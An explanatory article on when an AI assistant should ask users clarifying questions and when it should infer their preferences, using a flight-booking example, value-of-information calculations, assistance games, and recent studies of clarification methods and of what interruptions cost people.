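# When an AI Assistant Should Ask People What They Want and When It Should Infer It

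## The choice between asking and inferring

An AI assistant is a program that carries out requests, such as writing code, answering questions, buying things and arranging travel. People rarely state everything that matters to them in a request, so the assistant has to either ask about the rest or infer it. It can infer what a person probably wants from its training, from what other people chose, or from records of what that person did before. Asking takes the person's time, but the assistant may infer wrongly.

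*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the request "book me a flight to London" to show how much a short instruction leaves out, including the budget, the preferred departure time and whether the traveller will accept a layover. If the cheapest ticket involves a layover, the assistant does not know whether the user would rather pay more for a direct flight.

The assistant doesn't know the user's preference, meaning which of the available outcomes the user would favour in a given situation. Preferences depend on the situation, so someone who takes the cheapest ticket when travelling alone may, without contradiction, pay much more to fly direct with a small child. The request is underspecified because several bookings would satisfy it, but the user wants only some of them. A more capable model does not by itself solve this problem. Dong and colleagues conclude from this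 that the agent must ask, but in their own example the agent has the user's flight history, from which it can guess the answer with some probability of being right.

### Five ways to book the flight

The easiest approach is to book what most people would want. If most travellers on the route take the cheapest fare, booking it suits most users, takes none of their time, and works even for a new user the assistant knows nothing about. But users who want a different fare get the same wrong booking every time.

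The assistant can also look at this user's records. If eight of the user's ten past bookings were direct flights, the assistant should update its belief, meaning the probabilities it gives to the different things the user might want. For example, it might raise the probability of "direct" from 40 to 75 per cent. Following the majority and reading the records are both forms of inference in advance, in which the assistant settles on a preference from training data, other people or stored records before the choice arises, without asking.

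The alternative is elicitation, which means finding out a preference by asking the person, and its timing can vary widely. With upfront asking, the assistant asks its questions before the task or the relationship begins and stores the answers. A new user might fill in a form about layovers, seats, airlines and how much an hour of travel time is worth. With just-in-time asking, the assistant waits until a choice depends on the answer. For example, it searches, finds that the direct flight costs £90 more than the one with a stop, and asks which to book. This is a clarifying question, which an assistant asks to learn what an underspecified request means. The user can judge two real flights instead of flights in general, but has to be there to answer.

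The assistant can also book something and wait for the user to volunteer a correction. If the guess was right, the user doesn't have to do anything. A correction can also fix more than the one mistake it points out. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that helps people build houses in Minecraft. The assistant had built walls one block too tall, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. Correction works about as well for a refundable ticket, but if the ticket is non-refundable, the user learns what the assistant assumed only after paying for it.

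### How preferences get into an assistant

An assistant built on a language model already has leanings when it receives the London request. Some come from preference training, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare alternative answers by criteria such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and the developer tunes the model towards the kind they preferred. These people have never met this user, so anything the model learns from them about layovers reflects their pooled views. Laidlaw and colleagues also worry that rewarding models for a single well-rated reply does little to encourage them to reply with a question.

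Stored memory is more personal. It holds past bookings, notes from earlier conversations, and answers the user has already given. The third kind is the conversation itself, which includes the request, anything else the user mentions, and the user's answers and corrections. Developers and assistants gather the first two kinds before the choice arises, so only the conversation can be about these two flights on this date. Memory can also be out of date, because people change their minds (preference drift).

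Asking users about their preferences upfront can involve both asking and inferring. For example, a user might say "I prefer cheap flights" while thinking of holidays. If the assistant stores that answer and later applies it to a work trip, it is inferring what the user wants for that trip.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat comparisons, corrections and plain instructions as one kind of evidence, because in each case the person picks from a set of options. They assume that people tend to pick what they value more. If r(c) is how much the person values what option c leads to, the probability of picking c is proportional to exp(β · r(c)), where β measures how reliably the person picks the option they value more. With this assumption, the assistant can infer what the person values from what they choose.

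A correction leaves the options implicit, whereas a comparison shows them. A user who cancels the connecting flight, for example, could have let the booking stand. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the assistant may be mistaken about what the options were. If an employer's booking site listed only direct flights, the traveller's eight direct flights are weaker evidence of a preference than they appear, because the traveller never turned down a layover.

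### Where the question comes from

The idea of calculating what information is worth comes from decision theory, the study of choosing well under uncertainty. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961, reissued in 2000), Raiffa and Schlaifer set out to make utility and subjective probability usable in the economics of sampling, where someone must decide whether another observation is worth its price. Ronald Howard developed the idea further in 1966. The value of information is how much better a choice is expected to be with the answer than without it, so learning whether a user likes direct flights is valuable only if it might change the booking.

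*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied this reasoning to office software. Horvitz's program LookOut read an email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule an appointment. It then chose the action with the highest expected utility (the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability). In practice, it did nothing when an appointment was unlikely, filled in the calendar when one was nearly certain, and asked in between. One of the paper's twelve principles is to use dialogue to settle "key uncertainties", taking into account the annoyance of needless questions. Two others are to remember recent interactions and to keep learning by observation. LookOut had some version of all five ways to book the flight: it came with a ready-trained model of what users want, kept learning from the individual's behaviour,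 let users set its thresholds beforehand, asked when in doubt, and let users edit its guesses.

Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, studied a harder case, prenatal testing. The tests carry a risk of miscarriage, and women differ in how they weigh that risk against having a child with Down's syndrome. Clinicians often used one "universal" utility function, a single set of numbers for how good or bad each outcome is, and so recommended testing to every woman over 35. Learning each patient's own numbers meant asking about more than 70 outcomes, and people find such questions hard and often answer them inconsistently. Chajewska and colleagues proposed a program that starts from the spread of values among similar people. It then asks the question with the highest value of information, updates its estimate of the patient's values,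 and repeats this until the expected loss from stopping is small enough. Starting with inference and refining it with questions is more sensible than relying on only one of them.

*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) identifies a flaw in judging questions one at a time. Sometimes no single answer would change the decision but two together would, and a program that looks only one question ahead then asks neither. The paper therefore treats elicitation as a sequence of moves, each of which is either a question, which burdens the user, or a final decision, which ends the process. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard model of acting step by step when part of the situation is hidden, in this case what the user wants. Boutilier also observes that a good decision usually requires knowing only a fraction of a person's preferences.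 If every flight to London that day is direct, the user's feelings about layovers don't affect the booking.

### Assistance games

In all of this work, the person mostly answers questions. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the person a second player. In their model, now better known as an assistance game, a person and an assistant share one goal that only the person knows. Alan Fern and colleagues had published a similar model in 2014, which treated the person as part of the environment rather than as a player. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the example of a human and a robot preparing a meal together when only the human knows the recipe.

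Formally, the game begins with a random draw of a starting state and a parameter θ, which encodes what the person wants. For the traveller, θ might be the price at which a direct flight stops being worth it. The person sees θ, but the assistant knows only how likely each value is. At every step, both players see the current state s, act, and receive the same reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where a_H is the person's action and a_R the assistant's. The players try to maximize the sum of these rewards, with later rewards counting somewhat less.

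Because the assistant's reward depends on the true θ, the assistant gains by learning θ, and the person gains by helping it learn. The assistant doesn't need a separate rule telling it to ask, because asking is one of its available actions and is worth taking when it leads to more reward than the alternatives. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that an assistant can act optimally while tracking only the current state and its belief about θ.

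A person can sometimes do better by making a slightly worse choice that shows a robot what they want. In one published example, a person makes two items, any mix of paperclips and staples, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52. If the person considers only their own two items, they will make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that starts with no idea of θ, and assumes the person is doing what is best in the moment, learns only that θ is above one half. It makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person had made one of each, worth 1.00, the robot would have inferred an even split and made 50 of each, worth 50. The person would have lost 0.04 on their own items and gained 3.2 on the robot's.

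Past bookings are like the two paperclips. The user made them to travel, not to teach the assistant, so a traveller who narrowly preferred the direct flight eight times leaves the same record as one who would never consider a layover. A user who knows that the assistant is learning can say "direct, but only just". However, the basic game makes the strong assumptions that the person has a definite θ, knows it, and keeps it throughout.

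### Long tasks with little supervision

Researchers on language models have lately returned to this older work. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) describe today's assistants as having to guess what the user wants or ask, and they draw on the tradition of Horvitz and Boutilier to define the value of a question. Researchers have good reason to return to this work now that some assistants can act as well as reply. When a chatbot misreads a request, the user usually sees the reply at once and corrects it. An agent, a system that can run code, send messages and buy things, may act on the same misreading for a long time.

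METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates a task by how long a human expert would need to do it. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded about half the time on software tasks of around five hours, and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, did so on tasks of about twelve hours. The second figure is rough, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the exponential growth in some abilities had continued.

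Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, typically works for about 45 seconds before it stops. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand runs went from under 25 minutes to over 45. Newer users let the agent act without approving each step in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. They had, in effect, moved from being asked about each step to making corrections. When the agent stopped itself, it did so 35 per cent of the time to offer a choice between approaches and 13 per cent of the time to clarify a vague or incomplete request.

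A job of several hours contains many choices like the one between the two flights, and the original request does not mention most of them. If the agent asks about each one, the user has to supervise it again. If it stops to ask a question at midnight, it may sit idle until morning. But if it guesses wrong in the first ten minutes, it can build hours of work on the mistake before anyone can correct it. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 per cent of the agent actions on its public interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but undoing an action does not recover the time spent on later work that relied on it.

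Noticing which of those choices the user would care about also takes judgment, and a program cannot check that judgment the way it checks whether code runs. Newsroom America reports that METR's update found models still weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

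## What a question is worth

Suppose an assistant is choosing between a cheap flight to London with a layover and a more expensive direct one. It estimates a 70 per cent chance that the user would want the cheap one. The right flight is worth 10 to this user and the wrong one is worth 0. These numbers are invented, but they are enough to calculate what asking "cheap or direct?" would be worth.

### The calculation

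If the assistant doesn't ask, its best choice is the cheap flight, which has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7. If it asks and the user always answers correctly, it always books the right flight, for a value of 10. The difference, 3, is the value of information. The assistant should ask if the user's time and trouble in answering amount to less than 3 on the same scale. Otherwise it should book the cheap flight.

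Dong and colleagues write out the same steps for any number of options. Let b(θ) be the probability the assistant assigns to the user wanting θ, and let U(θ, a) be how good action a is for a user who wants θ.

- The best expected outcome under the present belief is V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ) · U(θ, a).
- An answer y to question q would change the belief from b to b_y. The average best outcome over the possible answers is Σ p(y | q, b) · V(b_y), where p(y | q, b) is the probability of hearing y.
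- The value of information is the difference, VoI(q) = Σ p(y | q, b) · V(b_y) − V(b).
- The assistant asks only if VoI(q) is greater than the question cost c. If several questions pass, it asks the one with the largest surplus.

Real answers are sometimes wrong, because the user misreads the question or is thinking of last summer's holiday. Suppose the answer is right 90 per cent of the time. The assistant would then hear "cheap" 66 per cent of the time, and its belief in "cheap" would rise to about 95 per cent. The rest of the time it would hear "direct", and its belief in "direct" would rise from 30 to about 79 per cent. Following the answer is the best choice in both cases, so the assistant books the right flight 90 per cent of the time. The expected value is therefore 9, and the question is worth 2.

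Now suppose the assistant starts out 95 per cent sure of "cheap", because the user has taken the cheap flight on nearly every past trip. Booking the cheap flight without asking is worth 9.5. If the assistant asks and hears "direct", its belief in "cheap" falls to 68 per cent, which is still more than half, so it books the cheap flight. The question is worth nothing because no reply would change the booking.

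With two options and these payoffs, an answer that is right with probability r is worth 10 × (r − p), where p is the probability that the assistant's guess is already right. If r is no larger than p, the answer is worth nothing. A perfect answer is worth only 0.5 when the assistant's guess is already 95 per cent likely to be right.

### Why a free answer cannot hurt

The value of information is never negative. Tuisov (2026) gives a short proof in *Search as Computation Allocation*. After hearing the answer, the assistant can always ignore it and do what it had planned, which has the same expected value as before. It changes its plan only if another action now looks better.

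*Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) sets out two facts that give a geometric version of the argument. V(b) is a convex function of the belief, meaning that it curves upwards, and the beliefs after the possible answers average out to the belief before the question. The average of a convex function over several points is never below its value at their average, so the average of V after the answers is never below V before the question.

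The guarantee holds only on average. If the assistant is 70 per cent sure the user wants the cheap flight and the user's answer is 90 per cent reliable, then 7 per cent of the time the user wants the cheap flight, says "direct" by mistake and gets the wrong ticket. In those cases, not asking would have been better. But 27 per cent of the time, asking corrects a booking that would have been wrong. The net gain is 20 percentage points, and a correct booking is worth 10, which gives the value of 2 worked out above.

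The answer also has to take no effort to get, and the assistant has to know how reliable it is. If the assistant treats an answer as 90 per cent reliable when it is only 60 per cent reliable, it will follow the answer and score 6, when it could have scored 7 by not asking. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, point out two more conditions. The assistant gains nothing from asking if it would do the same thing whatever the answer. The proof also assumes that the assistant chooses from the same list of actions before and after the answer. A language model generates new options each time and may fail to come up with a good one, so the answer has to be valuable enough to make up for that risk.

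### Information gain and confidence thresholds

Many methods for deciding when to ask depend only on how uncertain the assistant is. One common measure is expected information gain, the average amount an answer should reduce uncertainty, whether or not it changes the choice. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H(b) = −Σ b(θ) · log₂ b(θ), in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy. The expected information gain of a question is H(b) − Σ p(y | q, b) · H(b_y).

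For the flight question, the two measures come out as follows.

| Belief in "cheap" | Reliability of the answer | Value without asking | Value with the answer | Value of information | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100% | 7 | 10 | 3 | 0.88 bits |
| 70% | 90% | 7 | 9 | 2 | 0.46 bits |
| 95% | 100% | 9.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.29 bits |
| 95% | 90% | 9.5 | 9.5 | 0 | 0.12 bits |

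The answer in the last row removes about 40 per cent of the remaining uncertainty but is useless for booking a flight.

Tuisov proves that the two measures are equal in one special case, when the assistant's only job is to state probabilities and its loss is −log q, where q is the probability it gave to the truth. A weather forecaster might be scored this way, unlike a travel agent. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) credits the statistician Morris DeGroot with the more general idea of defining a separate version of entropy for each kind of loss.

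Outside the special case, information gain can rank questions very badly. Tuisov proves this with two coins, but it can also happen with a booking. Suppose the user is equally likely to want a window or an aisle seat, and the wrong seat means a loss of 0.1. There is also a 10 per cent chance that the user needs to arrive the night before, and getting that wrong means a loss of 10. Asking about the seat gains a full bit of information but is worth only 0.05, while asking about the arrival gains less than half a bit and is worth 1. Reducing the loss from a wrong seat towards zero makes the ranking as bad as one likes. Tuisov also proves that if the possible loss is bounded, an answer that carries very little information can't be worth much. So low information gain can rule a question out, but high information gain doesn't show that a question is worth asking.

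A confidence threshold is simpler still. The assistant keeps asking until it is, say, 90 per cent sure of its best guess. In the flight example with perfect answers, a question is worth 10 × (1 − p), so a 90 per cent threshold is exactly right if the burden of asking is 1. If the burden is 3, the right threshold is 70 per cent. If the burden is 1 but the flight matters ten times as much, it is 99 per cent. The right threshold depends on both the stakes and the burden of asking, so someone has to reset it whenever either changes.

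A question can become worth asking when one mistake is much more serious than the other, even if the belief, the reliability of the answer and the information gain stay the same. In the earlier example, the assistant was 95 per cent sure that the user wanted the cheap flight, and a 90 per cent reliable answer was worth nothing. If a user who wants the direct flight would miss a wedding because of the layover, booking the cheap flight for that user might be worth −90. Booking it without asking then has an expected value of 5. If the assistant asks, and books the direct flight whenever it hears "direct", the expected value is 8.55, so the question is worth 3.55. An assistant that asks only when its confidence is below 90 per cent would not ask in either case.

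People do seem to take the stakes into account. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that the value of a perfect answer equals the expected regret of acting now, which is how much a person should expect to lose compared with acting on full information. In the flight example, that is a 30 per cent chance of losing 10. In one experiment, 125 people answered questions like "What drinks do you have?" as if they were behind a bar. They could list everything, guess what kind of drink the customer wanted, or ask. Not knowing the customer's tastes made them ask more often when there were many drinks, and list everything more often when there were few.

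In a second experiment, 120 people rated how likely they were to act or ask when a friend told them to do something. A mistake might mean opening the wrong kitchen cabinet or breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. People were more inclined to ask when a mistake would have worse consequences, although uncertainty had a bigger effect than the consequences did. The rating for asking rose by about 20 points out of 100 when there were two possible cabinets instead of one, but adding a third didn't raise it further. People seem to have made a rough check on whether there was anything to ask about, rather than a fine calculation. Tsvilodub and colleagues fitted their model only to the bar experiment, where it predicted the answers better than versions that left out either uncertainty or the consequences of a mistake.

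### Asking the question that splits the options best

Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, built a method on expected information gain. One of their examples is the request "Write a function to search for an item in a list," which leaves open whether the function should return the item's position or just true or false, and what it should do if the item appears twice. Their method has a language model write a varied set of solutions and a few candidate questions. It then works out what answer each solution implies for each question, and asks the question that splits the solutions most evenly, ideally in half if it is a yes-or-no question. The user's reply rules out some of the solutions, and the process repeats with the rest.

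Kobalczyk and colleagues tested this method on a ten-round guessing game with 15 secret animals. Its questions narrowed down the possible animals faster than questions the model chose by its own judgment. The method worked best when it treated every remaining animal as equally likely. Using the model's own probabilities gave clearly worse questions, which the researchers attributed to bias in those probabilities.

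They also tried it on programming problems, where a "question" was a test case for the user to confirm or complete. After four questions, the programs were correct more often when the model used the method than when it simply made up its own questions. The more capable models gained less, perhaps because their own questions were already better.

Information gain is a reasonable measure for these tasks, because every wrong animal is equally wrong and so is every program that fails its tests. But it doesn't determine when the assistant should stop asking. The method's formula subtracts a penalty for each question from the information gain, but the penalty represents the user's time and the gain is measured in bits. In the experiments the penalty is the same for every question, so it doesn't affect which one the method picks. Kobalczyk and colleagues list when to stop as an unsolved problem.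 They also note that the most informative question would list every solution and ask the user to pick one, but they reject it because it gives the user too much to read.

### Adding the stakes

Dong and colleagues' method uses the full value-of-information formula. A language model lists the things the user might want, gives each a probability, and proposes some yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions. For each question, the model predicts how a user with each possible want would answer. It then re-estimates the probabilities for each possible answer and calculates how much better the best action would be. The assistant asks the most valuable question if its value outweighs the burden of asking. It repeats this process until no question is worth asking or it reaches a set limit.

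They tested it on four tasks:

- guessing one of 100 animals, where a right guess is worth 1;
- diagnosing one of 15 diseases from real conversations between doctors and patients, where a right diagnosis is worth 10;
- predicting which of three flights a user would choose, given the user's choices in five earlier rounds;
- shopping online for someone whose request leaves out details such as size and colour.

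They compared it with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, telling the model to ask when it needed to, and using confidence thresholds. They tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The paper reports that the method did as well as or better than the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In one of these, with GPT-4.1 and a cost of 0.01 per question, it scored 14.14 on the animals and diseases together, against 11.49 for the best confidence threshold. The scores add up ten animal games and one diagnosis, so a perfect score would be 20. But in the full results, an assistant that always asked 20 questions about the animal and 10 about the patient scored 14.40. When the cost per question is very low, there is little to gain from choosing questions carefully. At a cost of 0.05 per question, the same fixed routine fell to 6.00, while the value-of-information method scored 9.07.

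The method succeeded more clearly on the flight task. With GPT-4.1, it earned an average reward of 0.36 after about one and a half questions. An assistant that asked a fixed number of questions needed four to reach the same reward, and one that never asked earned 0.17.

Dong and colleagues also compare two conversations to show how the stakes affect when to stop asking questions. In an animal guessing game, the value-of-information method stopped after eight questions with the right answer, an alpaca, although the model was only 55 per cent confident. A 90 per cent confidence threshold would have continued until question 17. In a medical diagnosis, the threshold stopped at question 9 with a wrong answer, irritable bowel syndrome. The value-of-information method continued until question 13 and changed the diagnosis to constipation.

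The method did worse when the penalty for asking was high. With Gemini on the animals and diseases, it scored 1.38 at a penalty of 0.10 per question, while the best alternative scored 2.28. At a penalty of 0.20 it scored −0.96, when never asking would have scored 0. An assistant that calculated the value of its questions correctly could not do worse on average than one that never asks, because it would ask only when it expected the answer to add more to its score than the penalty took away. So the model must have overestimated how much the answers would help.

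### REVOIR

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues treat the conversation as an assistance game in their method, REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning). Unlike Dong and colleagues' method, REVOIR lets users answer in their own words.

In the version that answers factual questions, a language model first writes down five things the user might mean. It scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation so far, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. It then works out two numbers:

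- For the value of acting, it writes its best answer, grades that answer against each of the five intents, and takes the weighted average.
- For the value of asking, it writes five candidate questions. For each one it plays the part of a user with each intent, updates the weights after the imagined reply, and writes and grades a new answer. It then subtracts the cost of the exchange.

The assistant asks a question only if asking scores higher than not asking. Messages carry no penalty up to a set number of words. Beyond that, the penalty rises steadily, and at twice that length, it equals the value of a perfect answer.

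The first test used CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous factual questions such as "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", which is ambiguous because there are several versions of the film. GPT-4o-mini simulated a user who knew the intended meaning, and a second copy of the model graded the final answers from 0 to 1. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested an otherwise identical version of REVOIR that maximized information gain. With the small model Llama 3.1 8B, REVOIR reached a best score of 0.553 after 5.6 questions on average, while the information-gain version never got above 0.540, even when it asked nine. With GPT-5.4-mini, methods based on reducing uncertainty scored nearly as well as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

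These differences are small. The Llama model scored 0.495 without asking anything, and 0.619 when it was shown the right answer and reworded it. One method that REVOIR did not beat generated 20 responses at each step and took a vote on whether to ask. It scored 0.564, but it used more than three times as much text as REVOIR's most text-heavy setting.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also found that thinking for longer doesn't seem to make a model ask better questions. When they raised the reasoning effort of an ordinary GPT-5.4-mini agent above "low", it asked very few questions, and its answers did not steadily improve. They found similar trends with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. They attribute this to the models using the extra reasoning to improve the answer, not to decide whether to ask.

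An assistant can also cover every likely meaning of a question instead of asking or guessing. Given some room to reason, Gemini answered the Santa question by listing the actors from the original film, the remake and the television versions. With answers like this, it outscored every method that asked questions, including REVOIR. It helped that the grading didn't penalize length, but for a factual question, covering every likely meaning may still be better than asking. An assistant booking a flight can't do the same, because the user only wants one ticket.

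The second test used ADAPT, a simulated kitchen with more than 230 objects. The assistant has to make breakfast for someone with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food, and its score is the share of those preferences it satisfies. The results separate "familiar users", whose preferences were available as training data or examples, from "new users", whose preferences were not. The main results with Llama 3.1 70B were:

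| Method | Familiar users | New users | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| Policy fine-tuned to ask | 44.1% | 42.9% | about 10 |
| Always asks | 52.1% | 50.8% | about 22 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | about 2 |
| REVOIR, with examples | 58.8% | 56.0% | about 2 |
| Told all the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of preferences, compared with about 44 per cent for the fine-tuned policy, and asked about a fifth as many questions. It did this even though it had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while the other methods could ask as they went along.

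The examples that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues put in the model's prompt are the full preference profiles of the familiar users. The 58.8 per cent is therefore for users whose own profiles were among those in the prompt. The 56.0 per cent for new users is a fairer figure, and it is still well above the fine-tuned policy's.

The gain also depends heavily on how the assistant represents its belief about what the user wants. The table's figures are for a version that keeps a separate probability for each preference, such as non-dairy milk. Another version assigns probabilities to complete profiles instead. Without examples, that version satisfied only 33 to 36 per cent of preferences, about the same as an ordinary agent that asked a similar number of questions. Both versions used the same rule for deciding when to ask, so the rule alone can't explain the gain.

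### Acting first and waiting for a correction

In these tests, the task ended as soon as the assistant acted. REVOIR has a variant for the common case where the user can see the result and object. The variant adds the benefit of a possible correction to the value of acting. That benefit is the probability that the user will correct the assistant, multiplied by the difference between the value of a second attempt and the burden of making the correction. REVOIR approximates the probability of a correction as one minus the weight of the most likely intent.

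For the flight, that probability is 30 per cent. Suppose that the user can exchange the ticket for free, that having to answer a question or make a correction reduces the value to the user by 1, and that answers are always right. Asking is then worth 10 − 1 = 9. If the assistant books the cheap flight and waits, the result is worth 10 when the guess was right and 9 when the user has to correct it, which averages 9.7. Booking first is better because only users who got the wrong flight have to make a correction, whereas asking requires an answer from every user. Asking would be the better choice only if a correction were more than about 3.3 times as burdensome as a question.

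REVOIR changed its behaviour accordingly. At one of the middle cost settings, the Llama 8B version asked 5.2 questions on average when its answer was final. When the user could correct the answer, it asked 2.4 questions and received 1.2 corrections, and its score rose slightly from 0.550 to 0.569. The information-gain twin and the ordinary agents needed more exchanges in total when corrections were possible. So did REVOIR at the setting that allowed the fewest free words, where its total rose from 1.9 to 2.2.

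Acting first is a bad idea if the act is irreversible. With a non-refundable ticket, booking at once is worth 7 and asking is worth 9. Acting first is also a bad idea if the user may not notice the mistake. Even with the refundable ticket, asking is better if the user would miss more than about a quarter of wrong bookings. A layover is easy to miss in a confirmation email, so the user may not find out until the day of the flight.

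In the test with corrections, the simulated user compared every answer with a written note of what it had meant, and a wrong answer did no harm beyond the extra messages. A real person who asks who played Santa may not know there was a remake, and may accept the wrong name. Mistakes in ADAPT's kitchen might have been harder to undo, but ADAPT did not allow unprompted corrections.

### Where the estimates can go wrong

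Dong and colleagues' method and REVOIR both look only one question ahead, so Boutilier's 2002 objection that two answers together can matter when neither would alone applies to both. In the flight example with a 95 per cent belief in "cheap", a single 90 per cent reliable answer is worth nothing. But suppose the assistant can ask two such questions, and a mistake in one answer doesn't make a mistake in the other more likely. If both answers point to the direct flight, the belief in "direct" rises to 81 per cent and the booking should change. Together, the two questions are worth 0.31. An assistant that looks one step ahead gives the first question a value of zero, so it asks neither. Tuisov notes that the exact calculation, which counts everything an answer might lead to, is usually too hard. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues list the short lookahead as a limitation of REVOIR.

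A bigger worry is that the beliefs come from the language model. If a model assigns 95 per cent probability to "cheap" in cases where that is right only 70 per cent of the time, a perfect answer appears to be worth 0.5 when it is really worth 3. If asking carries a penalty of 1, the assistant won't ask. Overconfidence therefore makes the assistant ask less when it most needs to. Dong and colleagues checked their models' probabilities and found them reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases, the task with ten times as much at stake. In REVOIR, the same model generates the possible intents, weighs them, simulates the user and grades the answers. If the intents it generates don't include what the user meant, the later steps can't correct the omission.

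The assistant also needs to know how much each outcome matters. Dong and colleagues decided that a right diagnosis was worth ten animals. Real users don't supply such numbers, and some outcomes are hard to compare. Tsvilodub and colleagues found it reasonable to compare the effort of listing four drinks with the effort of listing eight. But they see no obvious common scale for an overlong answer, which wastes time, and a broken door, which may be impossible to undo. The flight example avoids this problem by assigning every outcome a number.

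REVOIR has so far dealt only with simulated users. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran a small check in which nine people read logged conversations and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them. The participants agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but they were more lenient and would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers it rejected. This suggests real users might correct the assistant less often than the simulated one did. The participants also compared pairs of answers, and when they had a preference, it matched the automatic grades in 41 of 57 cases.

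In another test, the simulated user brushed off a fifth of the assistant's questions with replies like "Just go with your best guess", and REVOIR's results held up. But a person who reads a transcript doesn't have to answer the questions, and a simulated user doesn't get tired of them. In both studies the researchers also chose the penalty for asking a question themselves. Dong and colleagues used a fixed amount per question, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues based it mostly on the number of words.

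## What a question costs the person asked

In the experiments so far, researchers chose a penalty for each question. Suppose a traveller is writing a report at work when the assistant asks whether to book the cheap flight or pay £90 more for the direct one. The traveller has to notice the message, read it, decide on an answer, type or click it, and then find their place in the report again. The assistant may be idle until they reply. The question cost is the user's time, effort, interruption and waiting, expressed in the same units as the outcome. Researchers have measured some of these parts with real people.

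### Reading and answering

Simple questions take a few seconds to answer. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020) had each participant read an Amazon product description, then hid it. A program tried to find the product by asking whether one feature after another was relevant to it. Participants could answer "yes", "no" or "not sure", and took 7.1 seconds per answer on average, including reading and thinking. The "not sure" answers took longest, at 10.8 seconds.

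Users take longer to answer in their own words, which *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys* (2025) attributes to the work of finding the words and typing them. "Do you want a cheap flight or a direct one?" is therefore easier to answer than "What matters to you in a flight?", but the open question may bring up something the assistant hadn't thought of.

Not asking can also take up the user's time. In a survey for *RecalibrateGPT* (2026), 12 heavy users of chatbots gave 96 examples of messages they had sent to put a conversation back on track. One user complained of "retyping the same constraints because the answer drifted". If a search assistant doesn't ask, the user may have to write another query. Aliannejadi, Kanoulas and colleagues (2021), in *Analysing Mixed Initiatives and Search Strategies during Conversational Search*, compared ways of asking on 49 search topics and found that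 the best approach depended partly on how much effort it took the user to answer compared with writing a new query.

### Interruptions

The effect of an interruption depends partly on its timing. In *If Not Now, When?*, Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) had 16 students edit documents, summarize short videos and look up publications on the web. During most of the tasks, a full-screen window appeared with a news item, and the student had to choose a headline for it before continuing.

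Beforehand, 25 people had watched recordings of such tasks and marked where each step ended. Adamczyk and Bailey predicted that the best time to interrupt would be between steps that most people recognized, such as just after correcting a spelling mistake, and the worst would be in the middle of a step, such as while typing the correction. The students' ratings matched these predictions. Annoyance was 56 per cent higher at the worst moments than at the best, and frustration 49 per cent higher. Random moments came in between, but the difference in annoyance between random and best moments was not statistically significant.

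The timing did not measurably affect how long the tasks took or how quickly people resumed them. The software recorded events only to the nearest second, so it may have missed small delays.

Interruptions can make people work faster but feel more stressed, so time alone can be a misleading measure of the burden. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008), 48 people played a human resources manager who had to answer three batches of 12 emails. During two of the batches, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged every two minutes with a question. Not counting the time spent on these questions, people took about 20 minutes to answer the emails when interrupted and 23 minutes otherwise. When interrupted, they wrote slightly less and made no more mistakes. Their stress ratings rose from about 7 to over 9 on a 20-point scale, and they reported more frustration, time pressure and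 effort. Mark and colleagues suggest that people work faster to make up for the time they expect to lose.

In one of the interrupted batches, the supervisor asked about human resources, which was also the subject of the emails, and in the other about unrelated things, such as how many hot dogs to order for a party. People took about the same time over the emails in both batches and found the related questions about as stressful as the unrelated ones. An assistant therefore can't assume that a question is harmless just because it is about the user's current work.

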